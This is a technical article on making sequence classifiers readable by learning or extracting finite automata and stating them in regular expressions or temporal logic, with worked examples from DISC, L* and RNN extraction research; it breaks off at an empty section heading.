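# Turning learned automata and sequence models into readable formal descriptions to check how they classify

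## Sequence classifiers and the notations that can describe them

A sequence classifier reads a finite series of observations and gives it a label. Uses include detecting malware and fraud, auditing transactions and diagnosing sepsis early in newborns. The most accurate classifiers are often neural networks, but a trained network is a large set of numbers, with no statement of why it gives one label rather than another. Researchers can restate some classifiers in a formal notation, such as an automaton, a regular expression or a formula of temporal logic, which people can read and software can test against requirements.

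A classifier can label a phone app as malware or harmless based on a log of its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as read a file or send data over the network. Before a company relies on the label, someone has to find out which patterns of calls lead to it and decide whether those patterns are acceptable reasons for it.

In *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020) worked on a closely related task, telling families of Android malware apart by their logs, and their classifiers allow this kind of inspection. The one for the family DroidKungFu4 is a diagram of at most ten states connected by arrows, and a reader can trace a log through it by hand. On the log *sendto, epoll_wait, recvfrom, gettid, getpid, read*, the classifier is in a state that stands for "this family" after *getpid*, but the final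 *read* moves it to one that stands for "not this family". Their software generates the explanation that the classifier would have accepted the log without the *read*. A security analyst may well object to a detector whose answer one ordinary call can reverse. With a neural network, the analyst would have had to discover this behaviour by trial and error.

### Traces and automata

A trace, also called a word in texts on formal languages, is a finite sequence of symbols that a classifier reads. The symbols come from a finite set called the alphabet, usually written Σ. In the malware case, Σ is the set of system-call names and a trace is one log. The simplest classifiers either accept or reject a trace. A task with more labels can use one such classifier per label, as Shvo and colleagues do with malware families. A classifier's language is the set of all traces it accepts. This set is usually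 infinite, so nobody can inspect a classifier by listing every trace it accepts.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that moves to one next state for each symbol it reads. Formally it is a tuple M = ⟨Q, q0, Σ, δ, F⟩ with five parts:

- Q contains the states, of which there are finitely many;
- q0, the initial state, is the member of Q where the machine starts;
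- Σ, as before, stands for the alphabet;
- δ : Q × Σ → Q, called the transition function, gives the next state for each pair of a state and a symbol;
- F ⊆ Q contains the accepting states.

Given a trace σ1, σ2, …, σn, the DFA starts in s0 = q0 and moves to si = δ(si−1, σi) for each i from 1 to n. It accepts the trace if sn is in F and rejects it otherwise. The current state is the DFA's only memory, so two traces that lead to the same state get the same answer, and they still do if the same symbols are added to the end of both.

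Two small DFAs over the alphabet {a, b, c} illustrate the definition. The *a-then-b classifier* accepts a trace when b comes immediately after every a. If a stands for opening a connection and b for checking its certificate, it accepts the logs in which a check immediately follows each opening.

| State | What has happened so far | On a | On b | On c | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (initial) | Every a has its b | q1 | q0 | q0 | yes |
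| q1 | The latest symbol is an a, with no b yet | q2 | q0 | q2 | no |
| q2 | Some a had another symbol after it | q2 | q2 | q2 | no |

On the trace c a b, the machine goes through q0, q0, q1, q0 and accepts. On a c b, it goes through q0, q1, q2, q2 and rejects, because the b comes too late. It also rejects b a, which ends in q1, because nothing follows the a.

The *even-a classifier* accepts a trace when it contains an even number of a's. If each a is a press of a light switch, the classifier accepts the traces that return the light to its starting state.

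| State | What has happened so far | On a | On b | On c | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 (initial) | An even number of a's | p1 | p0 | p0 | yes |
| p1 | An odd number of a's | p0 | p1 | p1 | no |

This machine goes through p0, p1, p1, p0 on the trace a b a and accepts it, although the a-then-b classifier rejects it. Both machines accept the empty trace because their initial states are accepting.

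State q2 is a trap, a non-accepting state that no symbol leads out of. Some authors leave such states out and let the machine stop when it has no move. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, keep them, so that every state has a move for every symbol. They monitor business processes that are still running, and traps are useful for this. They sort states by whether a requirement holds for now, fails for now, holds for good or fails for good. In the a-then-b classifier, the requirement holds for now in q0, fails for now in q1 and fails for good in q2. The even-a classifier has no state where the answer is final, because one more a always reverses it.

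A set of traces is a regular language if some DFA accepts those traces and no others. For example, the traces with at least one b form a regular language, which a two-state DFA accepts. Each regular language has one smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states, and the two tables above show the smallest DFAs for their languages. A DFA's memory is limited to its fixed number of states, so it cannot count without bound, and no DFA accepts exactly the traces with as many a's as b's. The even-a classifier needs only two states because it tracks whether the number of a's is even or odd, not the number itself. The limit matters in practice, since Shvo and colleagues report that their learned automata do poorly on tasks that involve counting occurrences or need a large memory.

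### Regular expressions and grammars

A regular expression is a formula built from symbols by sequence, choice and repetition. The expression *open read\* close* describes the logs in which a file is opened, read zero or more times and then closed. The star stands for repetition, and a vertical bar or a plus sign usually stands for choice. Regular expressions and DFAs both describe exactly the regular languages, so both running examples have an expression, though it may be harder to read than the table.

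A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that generates traces. Starting from one variable, the rules replace each variable with the right-hand side of a rule until only symbols remain. The two rules S → ( S ) S and S → ε, where ε is the empty trace, generate all traces of balanced brackets. No DFA can accept exactly this set of traces, because it would need a separate state for each depth of nesting, and the depth has no limit. Context-free grammars can describe every regular language and also some languages with nested structure, such as logs in which each function call has a matching return.

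### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how the truth of statements changes along a trace. It extends the ordinary connectives (not ¬, and ∧, or ∨, if–then →) with operators such as next, eventually (F), always (G) and until. Computer scientists proposed it as a specification language for concurrent programs, many of which never stop, so its traces are infinite. The formula G(request → F reply) means that, at every point of an infinite run, if there is a request, there is a reply at that point or later.

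A classifier's traces are finite, and LTLf is the version of LTL for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* gives the definition that most later work uses. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL. For example, G(a → X b) describes the a-then-b classifier. The formula is true when every position with the symbol a has a next position with the symbol b. The basic statements of the logic are propositions, and several can be true at one position. In a log with one symbol per position, the proposition a is true where the symbol is a, so one proposition is true at a time.

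Let a trace have length n and positions 0 to n−1. The operators then have these meanings at position i, with φ and ψ standing for any formulas:

| Formula | Name | True at position i exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next (also "strong next") | i < n−1 and φ is true at i+1 |
| WX φ | weak next | i ≥ n−1, or φ is true at i+1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n−1 |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every j with i ≤ j ≤ n−1 |
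| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n−1, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The trace a b a, with n = 3, shows how the operators differ:

| Formula | Position 0 (a) | Position 1 (b) | Position 2 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X b | true | false | false |
| WX b | true | false | true |
| F b | true | true | false |
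| G a | false | false | true |
| a U b | true | true | false |

Eventually and always both include the present position, which is why F b is true at position 1 and G a at position 2. Until has two features that English usage obscures. The right-hand formula must become true before the trace ends, so a trace of only a's does not satisfy a U b. And if the right-hand formula is true at the present position, the left-hand one need never be true, as at position 1. The operands are also easy to reverse. De Giacomo and Vardi reverse them in their English gloss, although their formal clause is correct.

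The two versions of next differ only at the end of a trace, where X φ is false and WX φ is true whatever φ is. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) states that weak next is true when the position is the last one or when φ is true at the next. Equivalently, WX φ is ¬X ¬φ. Infinite traces have no last position, so the two operators coincide there, and a reader who learned LTL first has had no reason to distinguish them. On finite traces, ¬X b and X ¬b are not equivalent, because at the last position ¬X b is true and X ¬b is false. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found students and researchers who read ¬X b as X ¬b.

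Papers also differ in how they write strong and weak next. Greenman and colleagues use plain X for strong next, as in the table above. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023) and *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) use plain X for weak next and X[!] for strong next. *LeanLTL* (2025) uses a separate superscript for each. The same formula, G(a → X b), can therefore describe two different classifiers. With strong next, it describes the a-then-b classifier. With weak next, a trace may end in a, so q1 becomes an accepting state while the transitions stay the same, and the trace b a is accepted instead of rejected.

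De Giacomo and Vardi define truth only at positions that exist in a trace, so formulas have no truth value on the empty trace. De Giacomo and colleagues allow the empty trace, which makes every X, F and U formula false on it and every WX and G formula true. Their convention suits the comparison with automata because an automaton always either accepts or rejects the empty trace. Under this convention, G(a → X b) is true on the empty trace and q0 accepts it, so the formula and the table agree.

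Combinations of operators can also change meaning on finite traces. On infinite traces, the LTL formula G F φ means that φ is true infinitely often, and F G φ means that φ is true forever from some point on. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on finite traces both mean only that φ is true at the last position. Specialists can overlook this difference. Shvo and colleagues illustrate LTL with an automaton that recognises when a person in an office is heading for a certain goal, and they give its property as "always eventually" reach the goal. On finite traces, this means ending at the goal. But their English paraphrase of the same automaton allows anything to happen after the person reaches the goal, which matches plain F instead.

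LTLf is also less expressive than automata. De Giacomo and Vardi note that no LTLf formula describes exactly the traces of even length, and for the same reason none can describe the even-a classifier.

Many classifiers read numerical measurements rather than symbols. Signal temporal logic (STL) can describe these using numerical thresholds and time intervals. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how comparisons such as x < 10 turn each measured series into a series of true and false values, to which the temporal operators apply. For example, G[0,10](speed < 30) means that the speed stays below 30 from now through the next ten steps. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a work on translating English into STL, defines the operators for discrete-time traces. At step k, φ U[a,b] ψ is true when ψ is true at some step k′ between k+a and k+b, and φ is true at every step from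 k up to but not including k′. When the interval starts after step k, φ must therefore already be true from step k. F[a,b] φ is true when φ is true at some step in the interval, and G[a,b] φ is true when φ is true at every step in it.

### Two kinds of description and two kinds of check

A transition table and a formula can describe the same language in different ways. The table is an operational description, which sets out how to classify a trace symbol by symbol. A reader can run a trace through it, as with the DroidKungFu4 log, but running one trace does not show what the accepted traces have in common. A formula such as G(a → X b) is a declarative description, which states the condition that accepted traces meet without specifying how to test for it. Regular expressions lie somewhere between the two. They describe a whole language in one line, but mostly by setting out how to produce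 its traces, and they have no direct way to write "not" or "and".

De Giacomo and colleagues make the same distinction between two ways of modelling a business process. An imperative model lists every permitted order of tasks and forbids the rest, while a declarative model states rules and permits any order that breaks none of them. Their example is a ticket-booking process whose rules include that a customer pays at most once, gets a ticket only after paying, and cannot both collect a ticket and cancel. A diagram of all the orders that meet the rules would be much longer than the rules. De Giacomo and Vardi suspect, without offering measurements, that people avoid automata and regular expressions as specifications because they find them "too procedural".

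Checking a description likewise involves both verification and validation. Verification tests a model against a stated requirement, which software can do. For example, the a-then-b classifier meets the requirement that no accepted trace ends in a, since every move on a leads to q1 or q2 and neither is accepting. The even-a classifier violates this requirement, and a checking tool can return the trace a a as a counterexample. Validation means judging whether the model, or the requirement itself, is what people want. If the recording of a log can break off at any moment, a log that ends in a may come from a program that did b just afterwards, and rejecting that log would be a mistake. Whether the right classifier uses the strong or the weak next therefore depends on how the logs are produced, which no tool can determine from the automaton.

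Validation needs a person who reads the notation correctly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, quote a published formula that they call a simple case. One part is G[470,491](z < 1.69), and two more parts set bounds on other quantities over nearly the same interval. Every symbol is defined, but to judge the formula a reader must also know what z measures and why 1.69 is the right bound. In their experiment, people judging whether STL specifications would guarantee a win in a simple game were right 45% of the time on average.

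The work has four steps. The first is to obtain a model that can be converted, either by training an automaton from the start or by extracting one from a neural network. Extraction raises the question of fidelity, which is how often the extracted description gives the same answer as the network on a stated distribution of traces. Training an automaton directly avoids this problem because the automaton is itself the classifier, though it may be less accurate than a neural network. The second step is to convert the model into a notation that suits the reader and the checking tool. For a DFA this conversion can be exact, and Shvo and colleagues list regular expressions, context-free grammars and variants of LTL among the possible targets. In the third step, software checks the description against requirements. Any property it proves holds for the description, but holds for the original network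 only as far as the two agree. In the fourth step, a person reads the description and judges whether the classifier is acceptable.

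## Training a classifier that is already an automaton

The most direct way to get a readable sequence classifier is to learn a DFA from labelled traces and use it in place of a neural network. The hard part is finding a DFA that is small enough to read but still labels new traces correctly.

A DFA can easily fit the training traces by storing them all in a tree, unless the same trace appears with two different labels, but the tree does not determine the label of any other trace. Researchers have therefore traditionally looked for the smallest DFA that agrees with all the labels. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (2026) reviews results showing that this problem is NP-hard and that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a DFA much closer to the smallest size than the tree itself. These results concern the worst case. For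 automata with random transitions, Cheng (2026) proved in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* that a learner can predict the labels of new traces in polynomial time, but the bounds are far from practical. Even in a simplified setting, the number of training traces grows roughly as n^573722, where n is the number of states.

Real data also contains errors, and a single wrong label can force the smallest consistent DFA to have extra states that only reproduce the mistake. Shvo and colleagues designed DISC (Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Sequence Classification), the method behind the malware classifiers, to tolerate some training errors to keep the DFA small.

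### Building the prefix tree

DISC learns one DFA for each label, treating traces with that label as positive and all other traces as negative. It first combines the traces into a prefix tree. Each node stands for a prefix, meaning the first few symbols of one or more traces, and two traces share nodes until their symbols differ.

Shvo and colleagues illustrate this with two positive traces, b and aa, and one negative trace, ab. The tree has five nodes, including the root for the empty prefix ε. Each node records how many positive and negative traces start with its prefix. In practice, a trace adds 1 divided by its length, instead of 1, so that long traces do not dominate. The table gives both versions.

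| Node | Traces that start with it | Positive count | Negative count | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | b, aa, ab | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| b | b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | aa, ab | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aa | aa | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ab | ab | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

### Assigning nodes to states

The next step is to decide which DFA state each node corresponds to. DISC treats this as a mixed integer linear programme, which means minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The variable x(n, q) is 1 if node n has state q and 0 otherwise. The variable d(q, σ, q′) is 1 if the DFA moves from q to q′ on the symbol σ. The main constraints are:

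- every node has exactly one state, and the root has the initial state;
- every pair of a state and a symbol has exactly one next state;
- x(parent of n, q) + x(n, q′) − 1 ≤ d(q, σ, q′), where σ is the symbol that leads from the parent to n.

The inequality keeps the tree and the DFA consistent. If the parent has state q and the node has state q′, the left side equals 1, so the DFA must contain the matching transition.

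The user sets the maximum number of states in advance. Two of the states are absorbing: one is a trap like q2 in the a-then-b classifier, and the other is its accepting counterpart, so a trace that reaches either has its final answer. The solver then minimises this sum:

error + λe × (transitions between different states) + λt × (nodes outside the absorbing states)

A node's error is its negative weight if its state accepts and its positive weight if its state rejects. The other two terms are regularisers, penalties that discourage a model from fitting accidents of the training data. The λe term penalises DFAs that change state often, and the λt term in effect favours DFAs in which traces reach an absorbing state early. Shvo and colleagues report that the two terms significantly improved accuracy on new traces.

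Four candidate DFAs for the small tree show how the terms interact:

| The DFA accepts traces with | Error | Transitions between states | Nodes outside absorbing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| any symbols at all | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| an even number of a's | 1.0 | 2 | 5 |
| no a's, or at least two | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| no b after an a | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |

No DFA can have an error below 1.0, because ε and a are prefixes of both positive and negative traces and each adds at least 0.5. With λt = 0.001, the value in the experiments, and λe = 0.1, the sum that DISC minimizes is 1.205 for the even-a classifier. The DFAs for "no a's, or at least two" and "no b after an a" tie for the lowest sum, 1.204, although they have three states and the even-a classifier has two. The sum does not include the number of states, which is limited only by the maximum. The tied DFAs disagree about the trace aab, and the three training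 traces do not determine which is right. If λe rises above about 0.25, the DFA that accepts everything has the lowest sum. The result therefore depends on λe, which DISC chooses by testing 11 values between 0.0001 and 10 on traces kept out of training.

DISC counts errors at every node, not only where traces end, because it aims to give the right label as early as possible. This can change the language it learns. Suppose the a-then-b classifier supplied the training labels. Many positive traces pass through q1, between an a and its b. If they outweigh the negative traces there, making q1 an accepting state gives a lower objective value, and the rule becomes its weak-next version. The even-a classifier is also hard to learn this way. Partway through a long random trace, the number of a's so far barely helps predict whether the final number will be even, so only the last few nodes of each trace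 provide evidence for the right DFA.

### Combining one DFA per label

Several DFAs may accept the same trace, or all of them may reject it. DISC therefore treats each answer as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. The probability of label c, given all the answers, is proportional to

P(c) × P(answer of c's DFA | the label is c) / P(answer of c's DFA | the label is not c)

Suppose one DFA accepts 80% of the traces with its own label and 10% of the others. When it accepts a trace, the odds of its label rise eightfold. If a second DFA accepts 60% of its own traces and 30% of the others, the odds of its label only double when it accepts. If both accept a trace and the two labels are equally common, the first label is four times as likely as the second. The formula assumes that the DFAs' outputs are independent once the true label is known. It also assumes that a DFA accepts all the other labels'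 traces at the same rate, which is unlikely if two malware families behave alike.

Because of this step, the final label depends on all the DFAs and their error rates, and a trace can receive a label even if that label's DFA rejected it. A reader therefore can't tell from the DroidKungFu4 diagram alone which traces the whole system will label DroidKungFu4. Each DFA is still readable, and software can convert it to a regular expression, test it against temporal properties or add a rule to it.

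### Accuracy on six datasets

Shvo and colleagues tested DISC on six datasets, each with at least seven labels:

- Crystal Island has students' actions in an educational game, and the label is the goal they reach next.
- StarCraft has the moves of scripted players in a strategy game, and the label is the type of player.
- ALFRED has the steps of household tasks in a simulated home.
- MIT-AR has readings from sensors in a real home, with labels such as washing dishes.
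- BootCompleted and BatteryLow are the two sets of Android malware logs.

One comparison was with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that updates an internal memory after each symbol. Another was with a DFA learner that lacks DISC's regularisers and merges parts of the tree only where all the remaining traces have the same label. The table gives the percentage of complete traces that each method labelled correctly, averaged over 30 runs, and the average number of states per DFA.

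| Dataset | Traces | Average length | DISC | LSTM | Unregularised DFAs | States, DISC | States, unregularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal Island | 893 | 52.9 | 78% | 87% | 46% | 3.9 | 166.6 |
| StarCraft | 3,872 | 14.8 | 43% | 44% | 38% | 8.8 | 170.4 |
| ALFRED | 2,520 | 7.5 | 99% | 99% | 94% | 5.1 | 26.8 |
| MIT-AR | 283 | 9.3 | 57% | 56% | 36% | 3.0 | 18.3 |
| BootCompleted | 477 | 206.0 | 59% | 65% | 69% | 9.7 | 321.3 |
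| BatteryLow | 283 | 216.2 | 60% | 70% | 73% | 8.9 | 325.1 |

DISC matched the LSTM or came within a point of it on the three datasets with short traces, but was six to ten points behind on the three with long traces. The gap was small in a test that rewarded early answers by lowering the score for a correct label with each symbol read. DISC scored 0.840 on ALFRED against the LSTM's 0.855, and 0.203 on BootCompleted against 0.218.

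The results on MIT-AR are less impressive than they look, because a model that ignores symbol order was right 66% of the time, more often than either DISC or the LSTM. DISC's DFAs for this dataset average three states and fewer than two transitions between states, so they can do little more than detect one or two particular sensor events and then output a final classification.

The experiments date from 2020 and used an LSTM that was small even then, with two layers of at most 50 hidden units each. They show that small DFAs could compete with a recurrent network of that size on some tasks. They do not compare DFAs with transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

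### Fewer states or higher accuracy

Each DFA was limited to 5 states on Crystal Island and MIT-AR and 10 on the other datasets, and the solver had 15 minutes per DFA. The solver is guaranteed to find the best possible DFA only if it finishes within that time. The number of x variables is the number of tree nodes times the number of states. BootCompleted contains almost 100,000 symbols, so with 10 states there could be nearly a million x variables, although shared prefixes reduce the number.

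Small DFAs are easier to read and less likely to fit noise. On Crystal Island, the unregularised learner had over 40 times as many states as DISC and was 32 points less accurate. But a low limit on states excludes some patterns. A DFA that accepts traces with exactly ten a's needs twelve states, so DISC could not have represented it in these experiments. Shvo and colleagues note that more states would help DISC with counting and long memory, but would make the DFAs harder to interpret and slower to train. On the malware logs, a limit of 10 states gave better results than a limit of 5.

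The malware results show that a more readable model can be less accurate. On BatteryLow, the unregularised DFAs were right 73% of the time and DISC's 60%, but the unregularised DFAs averaged 325 states, too many for anyone to check by hand. Size may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because each state of an unregularised DFA also stores a probability, while DISC's states only accept or reject. The number of states is also an imperfect measure of readability. DISC's DFAs for BootCompleted have fewer than ten states, but a reader also has to follow about 43 transitions between them.

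### Newer methods for noisy data

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) replaced the solver with gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. Its model starts as an automaton with probabilities on its transitions. Training lowers a temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are, until every probability is close to 0 or 1. The model is then an ordinary DFA, and a standard algorithm removes its redundant states. DeepDFA outperformed an exact solver-based method when the target had more than 20 states or when 1% of the training labels were wrong. The targets were artificial, with at most 30 states and alphabets of two or three symbols. Crystal Island's alphabet could be much larger, with up to 741 symbols, because it combines 19 types of action with 39 locations.

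Another approach is state merging, which starts from a prefix tree and repeatedly merges states that appear to behave alike. With noisy data, two states that should be merged may disagree on a few observations. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes additions to a software library for learning automata, sketches a test for this. The user estimates the error rate, and the software calculates the probability that errors alone would produce at least as many mismatches as were observed. With an error rate of 1% and 200 observations, five or more mismatches would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so a merge is plausible. Ten or more would occur less than 0.01% of the time, so the states probably differ. The test assumes that errors are spread evenly, but errors from a faulty sensor may not be.

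The symbols can be wrong as well as the labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies reward machines, automata that track an agent's progress on a task and determine its reward. In one example, an agent moves around a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Its sensor detects 99% of coffee machines and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other cells. Because so few cells have a coffee machine, there is only a 65% chance that a detection is correct.

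Their method, Prob-IRM, draws many possible traces from such probabilities. It then looks for the machine with the lowest sum of rule length and penalties for the traces it misclassifies. Traces that are drawn more often carry larger penalties. As in DISC, a simpler machine can be chosen even if it misclassifies some examples. Agents that used the learned machines performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones, and better than agents with a recurrent network. This comparison measures how well the agents did their tasks, not whether the machines were correct. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether it completed the task, so the labels contain no errors.

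Sometimes there are no negative traces, for example because recording a medical device's failures would mean letting it injure patients. The smallest DFA that accepts every positive trace then accepts everything, which makes it useless as a classifier. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, avoid this by setting a maximum number of states and looking for a DFA within that limit that accepts every positive trace and as little else as possible. This means that no other DFA within the limit accepts all the positive traces and has a language strictly contained in that of the chosen DFA. The limit is needed here too, because without it the best DFA would accept only the training traces.

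Splitting a classifier into several DFAs is another way to keep each one small. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) describes how to learn a group of DFAs that accepts a trace only if every DFA in it does. If a system had to satisfy both the a-then-b and the even-a rules, a single DFA would need five states that mix the two conditions. Two separate tables, with three and two states, would have the same total, but a reader could check one rule at a time.

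*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact automata from the recorded actions of agents based on language models, and uses them to predict failures and the next step. The state depends only on the latest action, which keeps the automaton small but limits its memory. Such an automaton can express the a-then-b rule if a missing transition counts as rejection, because the rule only restricts which symbol may follow an a. It cannot express the even-a rule, which depends on every a in the trace.

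## Extracting an automaton from a trained recurrent network

Sometimes people have to keep the network, because it is already in use or because it is more accurate than any DFA small enough to read, as the LSTM was on the malware logs. They can check it by extracting a DFA, which means looking for a DFA that gives the same answers as the network.

A recurrent network resembles an automaton. It computes each new state from the previous state and the current symbol, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and another function maps the final state to accept or reject. But its state is a vector of tens or hundreds of real numbers, so it may have infinitely many reachable states, whereas a DFA has finitely many.

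In *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr (2019) argues for extracting a DFA from a network instead of learning one from the training data because the data may be unavailable, finding the smallest DFA for a fixed sample is computationally hard, and recurrent networks generalise better. The last reason does not always hold. Umili and Capobianco found that DeepDFA, which learns directly from labelled traces, produced more accurate DFAs than extraction from a trained recurrent network, with sizes closer to the target's. Extraction makes most sense when the goal is to check the network itself.

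Extraction also has an advantage over learning from a fixed sample. The network will label any trace, so an algorithm can choose the most informative ones.

### Learning a DFA by asking questions

L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, is the standard algorithm of this kind. A program called the learner builds the DFA by asking a teacher two types of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the teacher's language contains a given trace. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete DFA and asks whether it is correct. If the DFA is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a trace that the DFA misclassifies.

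The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the cell holds 1 if the teacher accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. Since a DFA remembers only its current state, prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. The upper part of the table holds prefixes that stand for states. The lower part holds the same prefixes with one more symbol, which supply the transitions. The learner can build a DFA once the table has two properties:

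- it is closed, meaning that every lower row equals some upper row, so every transition leads to a known state;
- it is consistent, meaning that if two upper prefixes have equal rows, their rows stay equal when the same symbol is added to both.

Suppose the teacher answers queries using the a-then-b classifier. The learner starts with the empty prefix ε in the upper part and the empty suffix as the only column. The teacher accepts ε, b and c and rejects a. No upper row matches the row for a, so the learner moves a to the upper part and queries aa, ab and ac.

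| Prefix | Part | ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | 1 |
| a | upper | 0 |
| b | lower | 1 |
| c | lower | 1 |
| aa | lower | 0 |
| ab | lower | 1 |
| ac | lower | 0 |

The table is now closed and consistent. It has two different rows, so the learner proposes a DFA with two states. An a takes this DFA from the accepting state to the rejecting one, and only a b takes it back. The DFA accepts a trace when every a has a later b, so it expresses G(a → F b) instead of G(a → X b).

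The teacher rejects this DFA and returns a counterexample such as acb. The learner adds the prefixes ac and acb to the upper part, along with their extensions. The prefixes a and ac now have equal rows, but the teacher accepts ab and rejects acb, so the table is inconsistent. The learner repairs it by adding b as a second column.

| Prefix | Part | ε | b | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | upper | 1 | 1 | q0 |
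| a | upper | 0 | 1 | q1 |
| ac | upper | 0 | 0 | q2 |
| acb | upper | 0 | 0 | q2 |
| b, c, ab | lower | 1 | 1 | q0 |
| aa, aca, acc, acba, acbb, acbc | lower | 0 | 0 | q2 |

The three distinct rows are the three states of the a-then-b classifier. The row of aa gives the move from q1 to q2 on a, the row of ab gives the move from q1 back to q0 on b, and the other transitions are found the same way. The teacher accepts this DFA. The run takes 22 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

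L\* learns the even-*a* classifier even more easily, getting the correct DFA from its first table with seven membership queries. DISC had difficulty learning this classifier from random labelled traces, but L\* queries very short traces, where the effect of a single *a* on the answer is easy to see.

If the teacher's language is regular, L\* always ends with the smallest DFA that recognizes it. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of Angluin's original algorithm.

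A trained network can easily answer membership queries by classifying the trace. Equivalence queries are difficult because nobody can compare a network with a DFA on infinitely many traces, and the network's formula offers no practical shortcut. Extraction methods differ mainly in how they handle equivalence queries.

### Grouping the network's states

The oldest methods group the network's hidden states into DFA states instead of using L\*. In the late 1980s, researchers noticed that the states of a simple recurrent network trained on a regular language form clusters that resemble the states of a DFA. Giles, Omlin and others built extraction methods on this in the 1990s. Omlin and Giles's 1996 method divides the range of each hidden value into q equal intervals and treats each resulting cell as one DFA state. It then explores from the network's initial state, using the first vector it finds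 in each cell to decide whether the cell accepts and where each symbol leads.

Omlin and Giles demonstrated this on networks with 8 hidden values. With q = 2, such a network has 256 cells, but one with 50 hidden values has 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Later methods kept the DFA small by using k-means, an algorithm that sorts a sample of vectors into k clusters. But the user has to choose k in advance, and the method can't detect when a cluster mixes vectors that behave differently.

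The idea still works well for very small problems. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts automata from networks trained on parity, a task much like the even-a classifier. Each state is a hidden vector that the network reached after some sequence. If two sequences lead to exactly the same vector, the network will respond identically to whatever follows, so they share a state.

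### Refining the groups when they fail

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) combined grouping with L\* in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They used the groups only to answer equivalence queries, and split a group only when there was evidence that it was too coarse.

Their method starts with all the network's states in one group. Given a DFA from L\*, it explores the network and the DFA side by side, one symbol at a time, and looks for two kinds of conflict. The first is a trace that the network and the DFA classify differently, which is a counterexample. The second is a pair of traces that lead to the same group but to different states of the DFA. Because L\* produces only minimal DFAs, some suffix must be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. The method adds this suffix to both traces and runs them through the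 network. If the network classifies either one differently from the DFA, that trace is a counterexample for L\*. If the classifications match on both, the group was too coarse, so the method splits it and starts exploring again.

Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement, and every state of the DFA reflects something that the network does. But the method can stop too early. For instance, the first DFA in the example above accepts when every a has a b somewhere after it. The exploration would soon separate the network's state after a from its initial state. If the network's state after ac then fell into the same group as its state after a, the method would not explore further from there, so it would never try acb and would accept the wrong DFA.

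To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, with up to about a thousand groups, and supply a few extra traces as possible counterexamples. In the extended version of the paper, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) report tests on 180 networks trained on random DFAs. Without these measures, the extracted DFAs had about two states in almost every setting and agreed with their networks only 54% to 75% of the time.

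The next table gives results with the measures in place, for targets with 10 states and three symbols. Each row is an average over ten networks. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but simpler. Agreement is how often the DFA and the network give the same classification on random traces of 1,000 symbols. Dividing each hidden value into two intervals rarely gave a complete DFA within 500 seconds, so for that method the table shows coverage, the share of traces that the DFA could classify.

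| Network, hidden values per layer | Network's accuracy | Refinement: states | Refinement: agreement | k-means: states | k-means: agreement | Intervals: states | Intervals: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 91% | 68 | 88% | 6 | 67% | 77,538 | 31% |
| LSTM, 100 | 99% | 23 | 99% | 12 | 74% | 83,402 | 2% |
| LSTM, 500 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 12 | 89% | 64,720 | 0% |
| GRU, 50 | 94% | 76 | 92% | 12 | 83% | 100,417 | 14% |
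| GRU, 100 | 100% | 23 | 100% | 11 | 94% | 103,488 | 6% |
| GRU, 500 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 | 98% | 82,378 | 0% |

Refinement worked best when the network had learned its target well. The networks with 500 hidden values yielded DFAs of the right size, while the less accurate networks yielded DFAs about seven times as large as the target, because the DFA must also reproduce the network's mistakes. The k-means method did nearly as well on the larger GRUs but much worse on LSTMs, and Weiss and colleagues did not determine why.

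### Mistakes that extraction exposed

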